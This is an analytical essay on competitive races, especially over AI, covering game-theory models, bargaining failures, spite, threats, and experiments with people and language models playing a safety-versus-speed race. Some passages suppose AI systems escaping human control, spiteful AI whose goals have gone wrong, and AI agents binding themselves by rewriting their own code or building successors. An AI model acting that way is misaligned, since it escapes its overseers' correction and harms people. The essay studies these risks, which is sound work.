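A company racing for 0.61 units of time would more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 0.6, the company could raise its profits by only about a fifth before the lag became too long. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

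Each company may gain by agreeing to let outsiders see its unreleased models, because its rival then has less reason to fear a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Satellite images of data centres would be a poor substitute, because they show how much computing power a company has but not what its newest model can do.

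### When expectations decide

In the middle band, the same two selfish companies, with the same technology and danger, may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Trust therefore matters even to a company that cares nothing for its rival or the public. At a hazard of 0.4, trust would be useless because a company would take advantage of a rival that paced.

A company may need only a little trust in its rival to slow down. In the earlier example, the company with a small lead gets 0.370 if it slows down and its rival does the same after drawing level. It gets 0.340 if it slows down but the rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it never slows down. It should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will reciprocate. This threshold is low because the company sees at once what the rival does and loses little by trying.

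In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible and news of it travels slowly, so a company that stops first takes a bigger gamble. Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that the other will never stop, whatever happens. In one of their examples, the payoff is 10 if both companies stop and about 1.2 if they race forever. If both keep racing, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, while news of a stop takes two units to arrive.

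If each company thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, they race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Above 17 percent, racing to the end with certainty is no longer an equilibrium. If news takes 1.25 units of time to arrive instead of two, the upper limit falls to 13 percent, but the lower one rises to 11 because a company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Two companies that each put the chance at 10 percent could stop together with the slower news, but with the faster news they race until disaster, even if both are willing to stop.

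## How hostility leads to outcomes that last

Most of the spirals described so far could end. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives came to share power after a century of civil wars, and companies that are racing can still slow down. But if rivals are fighting over a technology powerful enough to determine the future, the result may be permanent.

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, loss of control and concentrated power. Each of these could have lasting effects. Even if none of them happens, hostility could still make the future worse. Rivals that both survive might carry out threats against each other, or refuse trades that would have made both much better off.

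### Disaster, war and dominance

Racers who cut back on safety make accidents more likely, but an accident does lasting harm only if people can't recover from it. They couldn't regain control of an AI that could defeat any army. A race to build weaker systems might cause many accidents but no lasting harm. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of an AI that powerful.

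War becomes likely, in their account, when a state expects its rival's AI to destroy its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before attacking the project, it would also have to believe that it could keep the fighting limited, perhaps by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. (Players in a war game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about governments.)

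Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, each with a problem. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the state wouldn't need to race either. It might hide the project, but rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might think they have a good chance of winning, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. The state would also lose its lead if rivals could steal the AI, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

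Even a terrible war need not do permanent harm, as Europe's recovery after 1945 shows. A war would have lasting effects only if it destroyed too much for people to rebuild, or determined who controlled the technology afterwards.

To dominate permanently, the winner must gain power too suddenly for rivals to match or sabotage, overcome nuclear deterrence, and then stop anyone from catching up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that even a superintelligence could do this. States can keep their nuclear command systems off any network that a cyberattack could reach, and if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years.

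If one side won, its hostility would also affect how it used its victory. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) suggests that a country in a Cold War mood would be less willing to let its enemies' values count when deciding what a powerful AI should aim for.

### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

Even bitter rivals have a reason to settle, because fighting is costly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A beats state B with probability *p*, and their costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any deal that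 gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war.

This is a problem for anyone who explains wars by spirals alone. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma can cause arms races, but this still doesn't explain why two frightened states don't negotiate. He considers three possible obstacles to negotiation.

One is private information. If each state is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know about their armies, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

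Another obstacle is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance once A has a new weapon. By then, war would cost B more than it could expect to gain, so A could give B nothing without provoking an attack. B can expect $30 from fighting now, so it will attack unless A hands over $30 before the weapon arrives, and A may be able to hand over only $20. B can't rely on a promise of more later, because nothing would hold A to it. If B's chance were going to fall only to 40 percent, B could still expect $20 later, and another $10 now would be enough to prevent war.

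Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war usually treated as distinct, including preventive wars and wars over territory that would make its owner stronger. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of such a shift if it gave its owner a sudden military lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues on these grounds that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives.

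Fearon is less convinced by the third obstacle, an indivisible prize. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes a version in which two countries run a war simulator they both trust and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war, without the losses of fighting. Powell argues that the real difficulty is again commitment, since the loser of the draw may still decide to fight.

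Better information does not always prevent war, either. In the 1930s, Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell adds that a state may prefer war to paying forever for the forces needed to deter an attack. This motive for war grows stronger the longer the rivalry looks likely to last.

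### What spite does to a compromise

Fearon assumes that states don't enjoy fighting for its own sake. A spiteful actor, by contrast, wants its rival to do badly and will accept losses to make that happen. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count vengefulness and hatred of particular groups as forms of spite. Spite makes the losses from war seem smaller. If an actor values every dollar its rival loses at 50 cents, a war that costs each side $20 feels to it like one that costs $10.

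Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of building a powerful AI first and getting everything it wants. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side can expect 50 on average. But the two sides could make a deal instead. The ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could start by removing the insects that the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik guesses that such a deal might be worth 60 to each side.

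The same gain can arise even when both sides want the same things most, as long as each extra bit of control is worth less than the last. Suppose a side that controls a share *x* of the future values it at 100 × √*x*. An equal split is then worth 71 to each side, compared with 50 for fighting, and each would accept as little as a quarter of the future rather than fight.

With spite added, each side subtracts the other's value, multiplied by a weight, from its own. This is a negative version of the concern for others in the earlier games. In the last column, each side is more optimistic and believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning.

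| Weight of spite | Value of fighting | Value of an equal split | Smallest share each accepts at even odds | Smallest share each accepts if both expect to win 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 71 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 38 | 53 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 64% |

Spite alone doesn't prevent a deal here until its weight is above 1, when each side cares more about hurting its rival than about helping itself. But even at much lower weights, spite reduces how overconfident the two sides can be and still agree. Two overconfident sides can reach a deal without spite, but with a weight of 0.5, the same overconfidence makes each demand 54 percent, and no split can give both that much.

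Spite and enmity also differ in this example. If a shared disaster is worth 0, a side without spite already has an enmity of 1, because defeat is also worth 0 to it, yet it would still gladly accept a split. At a spite weight of 0.5, defeat is worth −50, so the side would rather everyone lose than its rival win, which puts it above the top of the enmity scale.

People can also value a compromise less because of who is on the other side. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that people who disagree on a salient issue often come to see each other as the enemy. If dealing with the enemy feels like a loss of more than 21 points, the equal split in the example is no longer worth taking, even for someone who feels no spite. When people hold a value sacred, offers of money can make them value a compromise even less, although Tomasik notes that they are more willing to exchange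 one sacred value for another.

Some actors would refuse to split the future even if they bore no ill will. If value rises with the square of an actor's share, half the future is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of winning everything is better than a split. If value rises in proportion to the share, fighting at even odds and splitting are equally good, apart from the losses caused by the fight. Tomasik thinks actors with increasing returns are rare. Actors with proportional returns can still gain by trading when they need different things, such as when one needs planets for their metal and another needs stars for their energy.

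### Threats that someone carries out

Threats are wasteful mainly when the target refuses and the threatener carries them out, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Clifton compares carrying out a threat to war, since the threatener usually sacrifices something to do the harm and may face retaliation.

Suppose an actor demands 10 from a rival and commits itself to doing 40 of harm if the rival refuses, even though it would lose 5 by doing so. Without spite, the actor gains on average only if the chance that the rival gives in is above about 33 percent. With a spite weight of 0.1, a chance of about 8 percent is enough. Above a weight of 0.125, the actor would prefer to do the harm even if it had demanded nothing.

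A spiteful actor's threats are more believable when others know it will accept large losses to hurt them. Others may therefore give in to a spiteful AI system, which is one reason Macé and colleagues worry that training could produce such systems. Developers could also encourage spite by rewarding AI agents for beating each other instead of for how well each does. Macé and colleagues suggest changing such training, but they are not confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. They also think others might offer a less spiteful AI worse deals, though they expect this effect to be small.

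Clifton is concerned about commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both throw theirs out, they crash. AI agents may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code or building successors. Being able to observe each other closely could make these races safer or more dangerous. A state that watches its rival can spot a doomsday device while it is still being built, but being watched also gives each side a reason to commit, because throwing out the steering wheel only works if the other driver can see it.

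Carried-out threats could spoil the long-term future only if several powerful actors survived and kept their commitments or their spite. Macé and colleagues think spite could last because agents generally try to preserve what they care about. The harm could be very great, since a threatener picks the outcome its target most wants to avoid. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if people can't prevent threats, the future could lose much of its value or even become worse than nothing.

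Long-lasting goals would help bargains hold as well. Tomasik thinks the best time to divide the universe is before anyone sets out to settle it, because negotiations between distant galaxies would take millions of years. But he doubts that AI systems could keep the same goals for billions of years as they learned and changed. If they couldn't, old agreements and old grudges might both end.

### When rivalry protects people and cooperation harms them

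Clifton sees an initial case for preferring a world with one dominant power, because that power would have no rival left to fight, but notes that research on international relations makes the answer less clear. Rivalry also stops any one side from becoming dominant. The Soviet bomb, for example, created the danger of nuclear war but ended the American nuclear monopoly. Someone who most fears tyranny should therefore want a more even balance of power than someone who most fears war or threats being carried out, and no policy reduces all of these risks at once.

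Rival countries may not always resist a totalitarian regime. *David Althaus's Shortform* discusses an article that puts the chance of such a regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. The estimate is low partly because other countries would have strong reasons to prevent this. Althaus thinks the risk of a totalitarian regime controlling a sizeable part of the future is considerably higher, and notes that autocracies often seem to cooperate with each other.

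Cooperation between two parties can also come at the expense of a third. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police benefit when the prisoners betray each other, and customers benefit when companies fail to fix prices. Competition also often speeds up discoveries. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay accepts these points, but argues that faster innovation is good only when the invention is useful and not too risky, and that general AI doesn't meet those conditions. It also questions the common argument that races are bad because rival teams won't share what they learn about controlling AI. Those teams also won't share what they learn about making AI more powerful, so secrecy may slow both kinds of progress.

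Even a bargain that looks fair reflects how much power each side has. In one of Tomasik's examples, ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and welfarists have 20 percent. A standard bargaining rule raises the ecologists' expected value from 80 to 88 and the welfarists' from 20 to 34. A group with no chance of winning has nothing to bargain with, so it gets nothing unless someone stronger cares about it. Animals and people not yet born are always in this position. Forethought warns that a majority could also agree to ban something a minority values above everything else.

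These are reasons to ask who is missing from a deal, but they don't make hostility attractive. The weaker welfarists still do better with the bargain than without it. Outsiders may do worse if the powerful go to war than if the powerful reach an agreement, particularly if the war ends in a disaster that kills the outsiders too. The case for rivalry is strongest where outsiders gain from the contest and the losers can recover, as when ordinary companies compete on price.

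There is much better evidence that hostility can wreck a bargain than that the damage would last forever, because we have very little evidence about the far future. Historians can study why negotiations failed in 1939, but nobody has seen a country achieve permanent dominance or two AI systems divide a galaxy. Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, and the values in the table are only illustrative. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes some moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely way to reach a very good future, but this is also a judgement that no record can yet confirm.

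## What experiments with people, groups and AI models show

Schelling's householder shoots because he is nervous, and the peaceful actors in Baliga and Sjöström's model attack because they expect to be attacked. Psychologists have tested whether people strike out of fear in this way, using games in which the only selfish reason to strike is to stop the other player from striking first. Other researchers have had people and language models race each other for a prize. The sums of money are small, so the results are better evidence of what can set off hostility than of how often governments or companies would resort to it.

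### Striking first out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired strangers at separate computers. Each player had 1,500 yen, a red button and one minute to decide whether to press it. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. A player who pressed first therefore ended up with less than if neither had pressed.

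Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, report that almost half the players pressed their button when both players had a working one. In another version, where only one of the two players had a working button and so had nothing to fear, one person out of 26 pressed it. A spiteful player would have had the same reason to press in both versions, since pressing left the other player 900 yen behind. Fear therefore seems to explain nearly all the attacks.

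Simunovic writes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same work, that players could not reasonably expect the other to want to attack. But attacking could still make sense. Suppose a player thinks the other will press the button with probability *p*, and that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average, and pressing it is worth 1,400 − 450*p*, so pressing is better if *p* is above about 18 percent. The game is therefore a stag hunt in which a little mistrust is enough to lead to an attack. Almost half of the players did press, so players had good reason to fear one.

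Mifune and colleagues repeated the game in 2017 with 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each student had 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if attacked. By the same calculation, the threshold was a third, and only 19 percent pressed. This fits the idea that people attack less when they have less to lose from being attacked, though the two experiments used different students and differed in other ways. Thirty percent of men pressed, compared with 5 percent of women.

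The experimenters also sorted the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students identified slightly more with their own group, but attacked members of both groups at the same rate, 17 out of 88 in each case. In the 2013 experiment, the rates were 32 percent against outsiders and 29 percent against insiders, not a significant difference. The 2017 samples were so small that the real rates could differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that merely dividing people into groups makes them want to hurt each other.

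But threats between groups can lead to attacks. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016) varied whether a group seemed to be on the offensive or defensive side of a conflict. People attacked another group pre-emptively when it posed a potential threat to their own. When the experimenters removed the threat, aggression fell substantially and the groups reached "full peace".

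These games are better evidence about what people expect than about how fear builds between them. Almost everyone who pressed the button in the 2013 game did so within the first second, so they had probably decided before the clock started. Players in these games don't frighten each other more with every passing moment, as Schelling's burglar and householder do. The instructions to the Hokkaido students also avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent", so the students were less likely to be acting out a story about war.

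### Americans, Chinese and Japanese

Fear may work differently between people whose countries have a history of conflict. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play the button game. Each student played three rounds, one against a person from each country, and saw only the opponent's flag. In the American version, both players kept $14 if neither pressed. If one pressed first, that player kept $12 and the other got nothing.

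Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and attacked Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese, and attacked Americans 11 points more often. The American students attacked all three nationalities at about the same rate. Jing and colleagues suggest that these students, from one East Coast university, may have been unusually liberal or keen not to seem racist.

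Players who had pressed the red button could then switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount and protected both from losing everything. A player who was frightened should therefore switch, unless they also wanted to hurt the opponent. In every pairing, more than half of the players who had understood this choice switched. But 15 percent of all the Chinese students kept red against a Japanese opponent, and 24 percent of all the Japanese students kept it against a Chinese one. Minorities of this size could matter a great deal, because in Baliga and Sjöström's contagion model, hostility in a tenth of actors was enough to make half of all actors attack.

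The students also estimated how many people from each country would attack them. The table compares their average estimates with the level above which attacking is worthwhile, calculated as before.

| Students from | Attacking pays above | Expected from Americans | Expected from Chinese | Expected from Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| China | 20% | 46% | 34% | 45% |
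| Japan | 18% | 57% | 62% | 56% |

Every estimate is well above the threshold, so a selfish player with average expectations would have attacked everyone, compatriots included. Yet in many pairings people attacked less often than they expected others to. Jing and colleagues think that fairness or moral scruples held some of them back. If so, a cooperative disposition was already preventing attacks that fear would have justified. It also suggests that people tend to think others are more aggressive than they are themselves. (The students gave these estimates after making their choices, so some may have raised them to justify an attack.)

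It is less clear which attitudes make people attack foreigners. A week before the game, the students had rated relations between their country and the other two on competitiveness, likelihood of war and optimism. American students who were more optimistic attacked less, Chinese students who thought war more likely attacked more, and Japanese students who saw more competition attacked more. Jing and colleagues take this as evidence that perceived rivalry leads to attacks. But they tested nine associations and found only three, a different one in each country, so some of these may be due to chance.

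The results for warmth are more consistent. Chinese and Japanese students who found the foreigners more likeable, friendly and nice were less likely to attack. In both groups, each extra point on a seven-point scale of these traits went with about 25 percent lower odds of attacking. These students also expected fewer attacks from people they found warmer. The Americans showed no such pattern.

To test whether attitudes cause attacks, Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two real CNN interviews. In one, former treasury secretary Hank Paulson was fairly positive about economic ties with China, and in the other, former Goldman Sachs partner Peter Kiernan was much more negative. People who watched Kiernan then attacked Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. Among those who watched Paulson, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

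This is suggestive, but the test of whether the interview changed the pattern of attacks narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). The interviews also differed in more than their message, since viewers generally liked Paulson and his clip better, but adjusting for this made little difference. The negative interview raised people's anger about China's rise from 2.3 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly reduce their trust in the Chinese people or government. So news coverage may increase hostility by making people angry as well as afraid, and reassurance about the other side's intentions might do little to reduce that anger.

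Another common suggestion is to ask people to see things from the rival's point of view. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes survey experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans judged a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first had to consider the perspective of the Chinese or Indian leader. The results were mixed. Even where empathetic people are more favourable to cooperation, telling someone to be empathetic may not have the same effect. Abbe (2026), reviewing research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that perspective taking carries risks as a remedy for misperception. Someone who honestly tries to imagine the rival's view may conclude that the rival is about to attack.

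### Are groups worse than individuals?

Governments and companies are groups, and groups compete harder than individuals in many experiments, most of which use the prisoner's dilemma. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect, and Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed the evidence for it in 2003. They and others have traced it to fear and greed. People defend themselves against groups because they expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals. People inside a group also feel more anonymous and can tell themselves they are being selfish for the sake of the other members.

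Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, looked for the same effect in the button game, where greed is no reason to attack. They had 399 Japanese students play alone or in groups of three. Groups had five minutes to discuss what to do. There were 50 players or groups in each of four conditions, and the reported test statistics imply these attack rates:

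| Attacker | Facing one person | Facing a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 42% | 34% |
| A group of three | 72% | 44% |

Groups attacked other groups about as often as individuals attacked other individuals. Lone players attacked groups slightly less often than they attacked other individuals, but the difference was not significant. If people were especially afraid of groups, lone players should have attacked groups more often.

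Groups attacked individuals surprisingly often. One possible reason is that a lone player's attack cost the group 1,200 yen in total, while the group's attack cost the lone player only 400. Another is that the groups, though stronger, attacked because they expected a lone player to strike out of fear. This would be a spiral of the kind Schelling imagined. The experiment did not measure what the groups expected, so it can't show which explanation is right.

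The discontinuity effect therefore seems to depend on the game. A study by Wolf and colleagues, which the 2016 paper cites, found it in the prisoner's dilemma but not in chicken or two other games with more than one equilibrium. The button game is a stag hunt, so it also has more than one equilibrium. Groups may make an arms race worse than individuals would if it is a prisoner's dilemma, but there is less reason to expect this if it is a stag hunt.

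A group can also harm its rivals because it wants to help its own members. In most conflicts this motive is hard to distinguish from a wish to hurt the other side, because the same act does both. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game that separates the two motives. Each member of a group receives some money and may contribute part of it to either of two pools. One pool helps the contributor's own group, and the other helps it too but also harms the rival group.

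Someone who cares only about helping their own group has no reason to choose the harmful pool, since the harmless one helps the group just as much. Mifune and colleagues report in a 2017 summary of research with this game that the great majority of people give to the harmless pool and few to the harmful one. There were exceptions in some experiments where people were under mental strain or the other group could not retaliate.

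This is encouraging, but real rivals often have no harmless pool to contribute to. A company can't win a contract, for example, without its competitor losing it. In the earlier models' terms, the experiments suggest that most people start by giving a stranger's losses a weight of about zero, which makes them neither spiteful nor especially kind. Experiments on groups with no quarrel may therefore be a poor guide to how groups that have fought for generations behave.

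### A race for a small prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which each person played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In every round both companies chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did:

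| Payoff in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2; if the two were level, they split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A company that lost the race ran no risk of a setback.

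Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by having them choose between gambles before the race, to affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In the rounds analysed, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

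The design may explain much of the first result. The table shows a company's expected points in three situations, assuming a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival that is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize from a safe rival, and it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent therefore barely changed the temptation to get half a step ahead, although it made a race in which both players always chose Unsafe much worse. People who ignored the change in risk may have been responding to the prize.

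People chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the version with a 10 percent maximum, significantly more often than in the other two. But Domingos and Han added this version later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant. A very low risk may well have encouraged recklessness, but this comparison can't establish that it did.

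The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last choice was Unsafe. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 70 percent of the time.

People could have behaved this way without ill will or even much fear, because copying the rival was profitable, though the pattern resembles a hostility spiral. A company that stays Safe after its rival's only Unsafe choice loses the race and ends up with about 9 points. If it also makes one Unsafe choice, it ties and can expect about 54 points, even at the highest risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that racers copy each other's dangerous choices than that they do so from hostility.

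The pattern is also weaker in the kind of analysis that Domingos and Han originally planned, which allows for some pairs being generally more prone to choose Unsafe than others. In that analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were only about 1.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

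The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with somewhat higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was only just significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when Domingos and Han left out the player's choice in the first round. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The simplest analysis also showed a weak overall association between being ahead and choosing Unsafe.

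Part of the difficulty is that a player's position results from past choices. Players who prefer Unsafe tend to be ahead because Unsafe is faster, which can hide any tendency to gamble when behind. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start. This would also better test whether players who are behind gamble, as they do in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

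Everyone in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would have been alone. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in the race models the winner's accident destroys everything for the loser too, so even a company that expects to lose has a reason to want safety. The experiment provides little evidence of how people would act under such a shared danger, and because the prize was £2, it is also weak evidence of what they would do if their lives were at stake.

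### Language models in the same race

AI agents might behave quite differently from people in a race, and researchers can test this by giving them the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play it and compared them with the human participants. Each race was between copies of the same model. Five of the seven were lightweight models built to be fast and cheap. The table shows how often the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

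| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

So the AI models were not generally more or less careful than people. The averages also don't show how each model's choices varied with risk. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level of risk, while Claude Opus 5 nearly always did when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did at high risk. In the payoff table above, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, but far worse when it is 90 percent. Opus therefore came close to the better of these two outcomes at each level.

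Opus had an advantage that rival companies lack, because two copies of a model that tend to make the same choice are unlikely to exploit each other. These results don't show how Opus would respond to a person or a different model that got half a step ahead.

People also varied much more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 sequences of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Opus sequence fell into one of two. If many companies or governments relied on the same model, their agents might all be cautious or all be reckless at the same time, unlike a mixed group of people.

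The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a person would do next, and the same was true for Claude Sonnet 5. It was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's moves. Even for people, predictions based on the state of the race were only slightly better than guessing, so most of why one person was careful and another reckless in a given round remains unexplained.

### Did the models understand the game?

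A model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" every time without keeping track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues therefore checked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 test answers about the game:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Working out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstructing the state of the race | 37% |
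| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

This model could recall the rules but could seldom work out their consequences. Its overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent when the prompt included the result of the relevant calculation. It often failed to identify its position in the race, so its choices shouldn't be called a strategy for winning.

The check did not cover the seven models in the main comparison. Some are far more capable and may follow the race easily. But until someone tests them in the same way, we can't tell from their choices whether they weighed the danger or reacted to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

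Wording did affect Qwen's choices. When Pham and colleagues gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and placed the game in different stories. Some stories changed the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5 percent of the time.

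Instructions about character had much larger effects. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were company executives with one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Going from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, Domingos and Han found that people's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how those people raced.

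These are different, because the experimenters measured an attitude in people but gave the models an order. Still, an AI agent that is cautious by default may become reckless in a contest if its operator tells it to be bold, so tests of its default behaviour reveal only part of the risk. An operator who wanted a more careful agent could also make it so by telling it to be cautious.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the AI models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams increases the danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither rate rose steadily, but adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the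 number of companies.

The effect of position was again hard to interpret. With no assigned character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When told to be bold, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Companies that often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to end up in front, so this reversal doesn't necessarily mean that leading made the model reckless.

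## Races between governments, from the Cold War to the United States and China

The players in a laboratory race have a couple of pounds at stake, but governments have raced to build weapons that could kill millions of people, sometimes against rivals that were far behind or had already stopped.

### Racing against an imagined rival

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission months earlier and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists.

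But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German scientists never got a reactor to work. The Americans approved an industrial effort to build a bomb that same year. They did not learn how little the Germans had done until November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team called Alsos read captured papers in Strasbourg.

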